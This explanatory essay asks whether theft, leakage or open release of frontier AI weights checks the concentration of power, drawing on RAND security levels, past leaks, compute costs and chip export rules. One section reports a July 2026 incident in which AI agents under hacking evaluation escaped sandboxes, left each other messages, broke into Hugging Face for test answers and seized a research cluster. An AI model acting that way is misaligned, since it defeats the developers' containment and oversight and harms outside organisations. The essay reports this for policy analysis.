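# Does the theft or leakage of frontier AI weights limit the concentration of power?

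## The question and the terms needed to judge it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, or frontier models, mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies that file and has the hardware to run it has the same model as the company that built it. Some writers find this reassuring, because if such a file cannot stay secret for long, no company or government can remain the only holder of advanced AI. Others think it is dangerous, because a copy works equally well for a hostile state, a criminal group or a careless developer. The dispute is about power concentration, meaning that a few people control decisions that others can no longer contest. Does the theft or leakage of weights make that less likely, and what harm does it cause?

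### Weights and the cost of a copy

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines weights as the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that let it turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. A file of that size fits on one ordinary hard drive and downloads in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

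Developers bear most of the expense of a model before its weights file exists. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures leave out most of the spending, because developers spend far more on experiments than on the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on research compute (the specialised chips and electricity that models need). Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Spending has kept rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the developer Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

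Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, they need only two further things: compute to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might work it out from the weights. Running a model of GPT-4's generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so text as long as a 100,000-word novel cost under 70 cents. The largest models need powerful hardware. The Dell machine listed as compatible on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a server built around Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

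The owner also cannot take a copy back, because a thief who returns a file may have kept others. While a model is only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch what customers ask of it, block some requests, change the model or switch it off. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, explained in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy someone else holds. Nobody monitors the new holder, who can also train the model a little further to remove its refusals.

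People who disagree about much else agree that weights cannot be recalled once they are released. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of published weights signed by Nvidia, Meta and many other companies, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, wrote in reply that nobody can withdraw them.

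### Theft, public leak, open-weight release and distillation

Four different events can spread a model's abilities beyond its developer, and arguments about "leaks" often slide from one to another.

Theft is the secret taking of weights by one actor, who normally keeps the copy private. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a short list of motives for stealing weights, argues that selling public access to a stolen model would rarely be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A state that steals for military advantage also has no wish to equip its rivals. The owner may discover the theft late or never. Nevo gives the example of the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. A group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software company's updates and had an estimated 14 months of undetected access to US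 government departments and large technology firms. The intruders copied emails, documents and certificates, but a theft of weights could go unnoticed in the same way.

A public leak is the posting of weights where anyone can download them, without the owner's consent. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days, a member of the message board 4chan posted the whole model as a torrent, a file that users share directly with one another. Cox reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one repository went offline, but the torrent had already spread. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed a second leak. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO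 confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his statement that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had posted a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Both developers had already given selected outsiders access to their models, so neither case shows how likely a closely guarded model is to leak.

In an open-weight release, the owner deliberately publishes the weights. A recent example is Kimi K3, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes as approaching the performance of the US frontier at a fraction of the cost. For the public, the result resembles a leak, since anyone can download the file. But the owner chooses which model to release and when, can test it for dangerous abilities first, and can attach a licence that law-abiding users will respect. The line between a leak and a release is not always clear.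 In a letter to Meta that appears in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread.

Distillation is the training of a new model on the outputs of another, which copies part of the other model's ability without using its weights. Microsoft's open letter points out that developers use the technique routinely and legitimately. It becomes contentious when a rival collects a closed model's answers on an industrial scale. Owners notice some of this. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) covered the companies' warnings in September 2026, and added that rivals who buy other people's conversations with a model are harder to stop than those who query it directly.

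| Event | Who ends up with the capability | Does the owner know? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The owner and one thief | Often late, perhaps never |
| Public leak | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Yes, usually within days |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Yes, by the owner's own decision |
| Distillation | The imitator, who gets part of the ability | Sometimes |

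A theft can become a public leak if the thief posts the file, and a company that distils a closed model may publish the weights of the result. Until the stolen weights are posted, though, a theft only increases the number of holders from one to two. People who hope that leakage will limit the concentration of power often assume that the weights will spread much more widely.

### Three kinds of concentrated power

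The most familiar kind of concentrated power is a company's market monopoly. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, classes AI models with books and television shows as information goods, which are expensive to produce the first time and cheap to reproduce. Markets for such goods tend to have a few dominant firms, because a successful firm can spend its revenue on better products and drive out competitors. A monopoly harms customers and would-be rivals, who need another supplier.

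One state's lead over others in AI is a separate concern. A lead here means the time a rival would need to match the leading developer's current model. Amodei of Anthropic says a primary fear is that an authoritarian government might build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority. Other governments have the same reason to fear an American lead. A rival state with comparable AI is the counterweight to such a lead, whether or not private customers can buy that AI.

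The remaining kind, authoritarian capture, is a small group's hold over its own country. A ruler, official or company head uses AI to seize or entrench unaccountable political power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, describes one route, in which whoever secretly controls a model through which people read and write everything can shape what they believe and censor at will. Anthropic's Amodei mentions repression at home alongside military superiority abroad, but the two have different victims. In the domestic case, the country's own citizens, courts and opposition need a counterweight to the strongman.

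Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the best American model and keeps it secret. The American lead over that country shrinks, perhaps by a lot, but American customers gain no new supplier, and citizens of both countries gain no new way to resist their governments. Whether theft "limits the concentration of power" therefore depends on whether the power in question is a country's lead over its rivals, a company's power over its customers, or a government's power over its citizens.

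### The two views in short

The case for leakage as a check on power starts from how easily weights can be copied. Howard argued that models are just numbers, trivial to copy and impossible to contain, and that it is dangerously unequal for a few insiders to have full use of them while everyone else gets a restricted service. He favors open publication and treats theft as something that secrecy provokes. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* goes further and suggests that weak security itself may be useful. If a loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead does not last and winning is worth less. The post presents this as a plausible effect and does not oppose better security. On this view, a monopoly on advanced AI is always temporary because the weights it depends on will be stolen or leaked.

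The opposing view is that leakage shifts power from those whom laws and voters can still restrain to those whom they cannot. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argues that an adversary who steals the weights matches trillions of dollars of spending and decades of work at once, as if the Nazis had received a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. On this view, the most likely thieves are the states with the best spies, and those states are poor protectors of liberty. A public leak also gives criminals and terrorists a model that has no working safeguards and that nobody can recall. Competitors who have lost their lead may then cut corners to regain it.

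The same person can hold both concerns. In their letter about LLaMA, the senators warned that centralised AI could entrench the incumbent firms, but also that models like LLaMA, once public, would always be available to bad actors. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on deliberate release, similarly says that giving everyone the weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but also ends any possibility of keeping the technology from criminals.

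Unlike other checks on the concentration of power, leakage is involuntary, meaning that it works without the holder's consent. This is its main attraction. Open-weight releases continue only as long as the owner finds them worthwhile, and an owner close to a decisive advantage has the least reason to continue them. An antitrust order can bind an unwilling company, but it requires a government stronger than the company, and it doesn't help when the holder is the government. The drawback of leakage is that nobody else can direct or stop it either. It also depends on a premise that Miles Brundage disputes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, that AI systems cannot be protected from capable states. He singles out weights as a good target for protection.

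### The order of judgement, and the comparison at each step

Someone judging a particular case can order the questions so that each answer narrows the next. The first question is who could obtain the weights. RAND grades the protection of weights on five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top operations of the strongest states. If only a few governments can get past a company's defences, what criminals would do with the weights matters only if one of those governments passes them on. The second question is how useful the copy would be, since the new holder may lack the chips to run it widely or the know-how to build its successor. The next questions are which of the three powers the copy weakens, what harm its misuse would cause, and how the prospect of theft alters a race between developers or states. These effects can offset one another,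 so anyone judging the case has to weigh them together under stated assumptions, and then ask whether deliberate sharing could provide the same check on power with less harm.

Each step requires comparing the world with the leak to the same world without it. Even without a leak, other developers usually catch up with the model's owner. Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, a gap that had held for several years. If that gap persists, a public leak of today's leading model would give the public its capabilities about six months early. Distillation also shortens the wait, and Epoch AI notes that a follower who can see what worked at the frontier may reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. The dangers of a leak should be measured against the same baseline. A criminal gains only the capabilities that freely available models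 lack, though for some weapons six months of early access might be all an attacker needs.

Expectations about theft complicate the comparison. *Hot Take*, a forum post by Peter Jordan about securing AI companies, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and hardly anyone would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever got there first could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan admits that the facts fit badly, since states could almost certainly steal from the leading companies, yet investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI. Still, the thought experiment helps separate two questions. Judging a single theft means holding fixed everything that came before it. Judging whether companies should guard their weights less closely also means considering how developers and governments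 would respond to the weaker security, because they would change what they build, and how fast, before anyone had stolen anything.

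## Who could obtain a copy of the weights

Whether a company can keep its weights secret depends on who is trying to steal them. A company that reliably stops criminals may have little chance of stopping a determined intelligence service.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

For a 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Many can be carried out without great skill, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a spare copy of the weights on a less protected machine. A USB cable that gives full remote control of a device costs $180. Other methods are mostly limited to states, such as reading the signals that hardware leaks as it runs,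 or seizing the building by military force. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Good encryption, for example, is little help if an engineer with the right permissions takes a bribe.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the money, skill and infrastructure behind an operation, and defined a matching security level for each. The last column of the table follows from these definitions.

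| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Who could still take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Professional hackers, criminal groups, insiders, states |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Criminal syndicates, insiders, states |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | The intelligence agencies of many states |
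| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | The strongest states, when they make the theft a top priority |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Possibly the same states, but less often |

SL3 is a strict version of good corporate practice. Staff work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, fewer people have access, and the company watches for theft by its own employees. At SL4, the company no longer relies on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Specialised hardware limits how fast data can leave, and chips protect the weights even while computing with them (confidential computing). The company also needs four independent layers of security, because a state may hold many "zero-days", flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

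SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights must be kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody may enter the room where the weights are stored unsupervised. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. Some of the equipment needed did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

The security levels describe how likely an attack is to succeed, and RAND's estimates of what attackers can do apply to a single operation. A state can try again. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64 per cent. RAND's fourth class of attackers includes states able to run more than 100 such operations a year. The specialists also disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3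 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

### Where the developers stand

Developers do not publish their RAND level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, recounts guessing in February 2024 that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some others well behind. Both are informed guesses that predate the changes companies made in 2026.

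The companies' own policies are better evidence of their security goals than of their actual defences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if the required protections were not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic presents the recommendations as what safety requires, so by its own account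 anything less is not enough.

For its current models, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This aim does not cover the attackers who matter most here. AI Lab Watch, which assesses developers' safety plans, pointed out in 2025 that the underlying standard excluded some insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. The exemption for insiders in effect also covers hackers who take over an employee's account, since they gain the same access. Anthropic plans to strengthen its security substantially by July 2027, but thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year.

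OpenAI's published standard was vaguer. AI Lab Watch thought it resembled SL2 or slightly better, and noted that OpenAI did not say which attackers it was meant to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had strengthened the protection and encryption of weights while developing Astra, a new model with exceptional hacking ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting that framework. Google DeepMind's framework, as AI Lab Watch described it in 2025, recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that could do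 AI research with almost no human involvement. The framework gave few details and no way for outsiders to check.

The leading developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing their weights, though this is less certain when insiders are involved. None of these companies claims in its policies that it could stop a top-priority operation by China or Russia today.

### Can anyone keep a strong state out?

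Sceptics start by arguing that a defender must close every route, while a thief needs only one. Governments have failed to protect secrets they cared about a great deal. Ladish's examples include plans for the F-35 fighter, which Chinese hackers reached through less secure contractors, and 22 million personnel records stolen from the US government. Brundage, who ultimately disagrees with the sceptics, adds that the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though Iran guarded it closely. That operation, Stuxnet, reportedly cost about $1 billion.

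AI companies are also hard to secure. They run a great deal of third-party software, change it constantly and answer queries from all over the world. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Brundage accepts that a company whose research slowed by half would lose to its competitors, and that the gradual improvements companies can make while staying competitive will not stop capable states from stealing the very powerful systems expected soon.

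But he thinks weights are unusually well suited to defence. He would not try to protect most algorithmic insights (covered in a separate 2026 RAND report), because an engineer can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two, whereas nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. Almost nobody needs the file, since customers only need the model's answers and most researchers only need to query it or train it further, all of which can happen inside the data centre. A company could therefore keep the file there, allow only certain kinds of message in and out, and cap their volume.

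If hardware limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, transferring a file the size of Kimi K3 would take more than four years instead of a few hours. Thieves could shorten that considerably by compressing the weights first, according to research published in January 2026. A busy service also has to send out a lot of legitimate data, and RAND's specialists argued heatedly about whether a cap tight enough to help would disrupt normal work.

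Brundage's best precedent for securing weights is the private keys that underpin secure connections on the internet. Some would be worth billions to a thief, the whole world relies on them every day, and their owners routinely keep them safe. But keys are easier to protect than weights, because a key is tiny and does one simple job, which a small purpose-built device can perform without revealing the key. Weights are spread over many chips and take part in every calculation. RAND called for a similar device for AI models because none existed. Brundage wrote in 2025 that confidential computing did not yet work for full-size commercial models.

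His standard of success is that stealing a model should cost much more than building it again. This is sensible, since a state that could build the model more cheaply would have little reason to steal it. But the standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. Leading developers already spend billions of dollars a year on research, so a state could pay for an operation on the scale of Stuxnet and still save money. A state that lacks the chips to train such a model would pay even more.

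No company has yet tried to run a frontier model at SL5, so nobody has shown that weights cannot be protected. Anthropic's experience gives some support to each side. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, though without equally strong physical protection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. According to Thiergart, it is an open question whether a model at SL5 could serve customers at all. Even if the sceptics' general claim turns out to be wrong, their conclusion holds for a theft attempted in 2026.

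### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several AI models carried out attacks themselves while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models ran as agents, able to act on their own through software tools, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. The sandboxes could still reach one internal service, which supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents used flaws in that service to make it pass on their requests. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to look for answers to their test. Between 13 and 19 July, they also moved further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

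The incident is good evidence that a barrier with one permitted opening is only as strong as the software at that opening. It also shows that warning signs can be missed. Agents had been leaving each other messages through the service since May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the people handling a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that outside researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. That is fair criticism of the defences in use, and it gives little reason to think they would stop a quiet, professional intruder.

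OpenAI reports that no weights left its systems during the incident, and the agents took over a cluster that supported the virtual computers used in testing. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since restricted access to weights further. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. The Center expects robust containment to take years.

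### Security is a filter

Whether weights can be stolen depends on the attacker, and each improvement in security shuts out the weakest remaining attackers first. RAND found 38 routes to stealing weights, eight of which were probably beyond criminals, terrorists and insiders but open to capable states. A company that blocked only the other 30 would probably keep its weights from criminal groups, but the strongest intelligence services could still steal them.

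At SL3, or partway to SL4, the outsiders most likely to get a copy are states with strong intelligence services, which will normally keep it to themselves. Of the three kinds of concentrated power, such a theft can weaken only the lead of the owner's country, and countries without strong intelligence services gain nothing from it. The states that benefit need not be rich or well governed. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or roughly $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations.

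Moderate security also blocks the people most likely to publish the weights. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including an employee who wants to break a monopoly by posting the weights online. LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta gave outside researchers access to the weights, which a developer at SL3 would avoid doing with a model it wanted to protect. Moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore makes a public leak much less likely, but a foreign state could still steal the weights.

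No security level lets in dissidents and small firms while keeping out criminal syndicates, since the syndicates are usually better at breaking in. Keeping companies at SL1 or SL2 so that leaks can help the public would therefore expose the weights to the syndicates too. The company's own government is a special case, because RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country where the intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

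AI is also changing who can steal weights. In 2024, mainly states had large supplies of zero-days. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes a model that can find zero-days in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If criminals obtain such models before defenders have used them to repair their systems, a company at SL3 could fall to SL2 even though its own security hasn't changed.

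### The record of thefts, and how to read it

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's current weights. The US government has documented distillation instead. A White House memorandum from April 2026, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), accuses foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Other incidents involved access to a model or the loss of other secrets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's systems and used its powerful Mythos Preview model outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks, but nobody took the weights, and Anthropic could end it within hours of finding out. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who took more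 than 500 documents about chip design.

Thefts may have happened that do not appear in this record. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish makes the same point using leaked records of the US National Security Agency, in which most of the listed targets never appeared in public reports of intrusions. He said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, though he cited no particular case. The absence of public reports is very little evidence that no spy agency has secretly taken a copy. It is stronger evidence against public leaks, because people would notice within days if a current frontier model were posted online.

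Weights that can be stolen will not necessarily become public. A state that steals weights has no wish to share them, although it could lose control of its copy. US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches, and WikiLeaks said in 2017 that it had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. But a leak from the state would require a second security failure, by an organisation that is probably better at keeping secrets than the company it stole from.

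## What a stolen copy is worth to its new holder

An intelligence service that has copied a frontier model's weights has the same model as the owner, but it will usually get less out of it. The service needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run it at the scale of a large company. To build a better model, it also needs know-how, most of which is not in the weights. The copy also loses value as other developers release stronger and cheaper models.

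### One copy and a fleet

Chips have to hold a model in memory while they run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. If each accelerator, or AI chip, has 192 gigabytes of memory, the holder needs 15 of them to load the model at 8 bits and eight at 4 bits. The 4-bit version that Moonshot AI publishes is a 1.56-terabyte file, which also stores extra scaling numbers. It would need nine chips, plus some memory for the text the model is processing.

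For each token, Kimi K3 activates only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are specialised parts of the network. NVIDIA lists 104 billion parameters as active, less than 4 per cent of the total. This greatly reduces the computation for each token, but it saves no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators, because larger groups serve many users more efficiently, but a single suitable server can still run it for a few users. In November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million. Any state could afford that, as could a rich criminal group, so a shortage of compute gives little protection against misuse that needs only one copy.

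A company or state that wants to use the model across an economy needs to run many copies at once. Suppose the owner has 100,000 accelerators, the thief has 20,000 of the same type, and each copy runs on 64. The owner can then run about 1,560 copies and the thief about 310. The thief's copies are as capable as the owner's, but together they write about a fifth as much code and analyse about a fifth as many intercepted messages.

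The thief can partly make up for having fewer accelerators by concentrating them on one purpose. If the owner's country devotes 10 per cent of its 100,000 accelerators to military work, and the thief's country devotes half of its 20,000, each has 10,000 for that work. A state with far less compute could match a richer rival in one field it cares about, though not in all of them.

A single copy is cheap to run. Moonshot AI charges $15 for every million tokens that Kimi K3 writes, so an agent that writes a million tokens a day costs $15 a day. A million such agents would cost about $5.5 billion a year at the same price, but there may not be enough chips to run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

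### The US chip rule of November 2026

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security aims to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case. It wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

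According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre needs a licence once the chips it provides to such companies exceed 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip rates about 15,800 by Nvidia's specifications, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, enough to run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 on 64 chips each. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions.

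The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres if they are linked to share work and data. Copies of a finished model can work independently, so a Chinese company might be able to spread them over unlinked sites and stay below the limit at each. A large training run is harder to split up, so the limit is likely to hinder building a new model more than running an existing one.

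Even without the rule, an intelligence service has good reason to keep stolen weights off rented foreign machines, because the operator or another government might discover them there. The rule would therefore affect the service mainly through competition for chips at home. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that cloud companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business since the rule appeared. It adds that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run finished models abroad. That training would use domestic chips that the state might want for a stolen model.

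Even so, China already has a lot of hardware. SemiAnalysis's data indicate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is about 750,000 chips, or more than 11,000 groups of 64. The chips are spread among many companies that already use them, but a government that gave a stolen model top priority could probably take over enough for a large military or intelligence programme. China can also buy some chips legally. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and weaker chips to China.

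Chinese holders also have some alternatives to Nvidia. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 on other manufacturers' chips as well. A stolen American model would come with software written for its owner's chips, and the thief's engineers would have to adapt it. AI is making that job easier. Moonshot AI says an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the company's work on tuning the low-level programs that run on chips.

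The November rule limits what Chinese companies could do with a stolen model more than what China's security services could do. It does nothing to protect the weights themselves, and it formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and that the government never enforced. Removing it makes little difference to theft, because spies would take the weights without a licence either way.

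### What the weights leave out

A stolen weights file contains only part of the method that produced it. The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* notes that the file lists the model's blocks of numbers and their sizes, often with informative names, and an engineer could infer much of the architecture from these. One contributor guesses that working out the rest from the numbers alone could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. They think the problem would rarely arise, because thieves who reached the weights would probably take important parts of the code too.

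Knowing the architecture is enough to run the model but not to build a better one. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the rest of the method. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as how to clean data at enormous scale. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The weights don't record which data the developer threw away or which experiments failed.

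A copy of a model's weights does not include everything needed to make the model again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Anyone can download and adapt these models, but nobody outside the companies that made them has complete instructions for recreating them.

The missing know-how is valuable because methods improve quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a holder who learned nothing new for two years after a theft would need eight times as much compute as the leaders to train an equally good model. The actual disadvantage would be smaller, because researchers publish some insights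 and the holder's own engineers would find others.

The RAND team distinguishes being able to use a model from being able to build one. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned this technique before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but could have used the technique to improve every later model it trained. The rival would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to do so.

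China's DeepSeek shows how far a rival can get without stolen weights. The RAND report notes that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests, though they were trained with about a tenth of the compute, partly because of the company's own algorithmic advances. (The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run; analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware well above $500 million.) A country with developers like these could learn from a stolen model and add its own improvements, while a country without them would have no way to keep up once its rivals had a better model.

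A thief can extract some of the developer's methods from a stolen model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects weights alone to reveal little about research methods beyond the architecture, unless the company trained the model on its internal documents, in which case a thief might recover trade secrets by asking the model about them. A reader of the post doubts that current models have seen such documents. Distillation, which trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs, is more reliable because the owner can't block someone who runs the stolen model on private machines. The thief can generate as much training data as its chips allow and use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

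### How fast a copy goes out of date

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three and a quarter months if the fall is steady. The table applies this rate to a copy that cost no more to run than any other model of equal ability when it was stolen, and that nobody has improved since.

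| Time since the theft | Cost of running the copy, compared with the cheapest current model of equal ability |
|---|---|
| 3 months | About 2 times |
| 6 months | About 3.6 times |
| 12 months | 13 times |
| 24 months | 169 times |

These figures are upper limits, because some of the savings come from better chips and more efficient software, which the thief can adopt too. Even so, a state that relied on one old copy would probably soon be wasting most of its compute. By then it could download a newer open-weight model and do the same work more cheaply.

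A stolen model offers no unique ability once anyone can download its equal, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives another estimate of how long a copy stays valuable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 93 days behind on that date, up from 64 days when Moonshot AI published its weights a month earlier. Several other leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

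Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months on its capability index since January 2026. That gap is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla calculated a gap of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October.

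It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models would eventually catch up if both trends continued. But Epoch AI found that the overall gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not yet released. If a thief took such a model two months before its release, and open-weight models matched it four months after release, the thief would have had a better model than any open-weight one for about six months. Getting the model to work on new hardware would use up some of that time. Benchmarks may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3 was noticeably less pleasant to use than the best closed models of the time,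 despite its strong scores.

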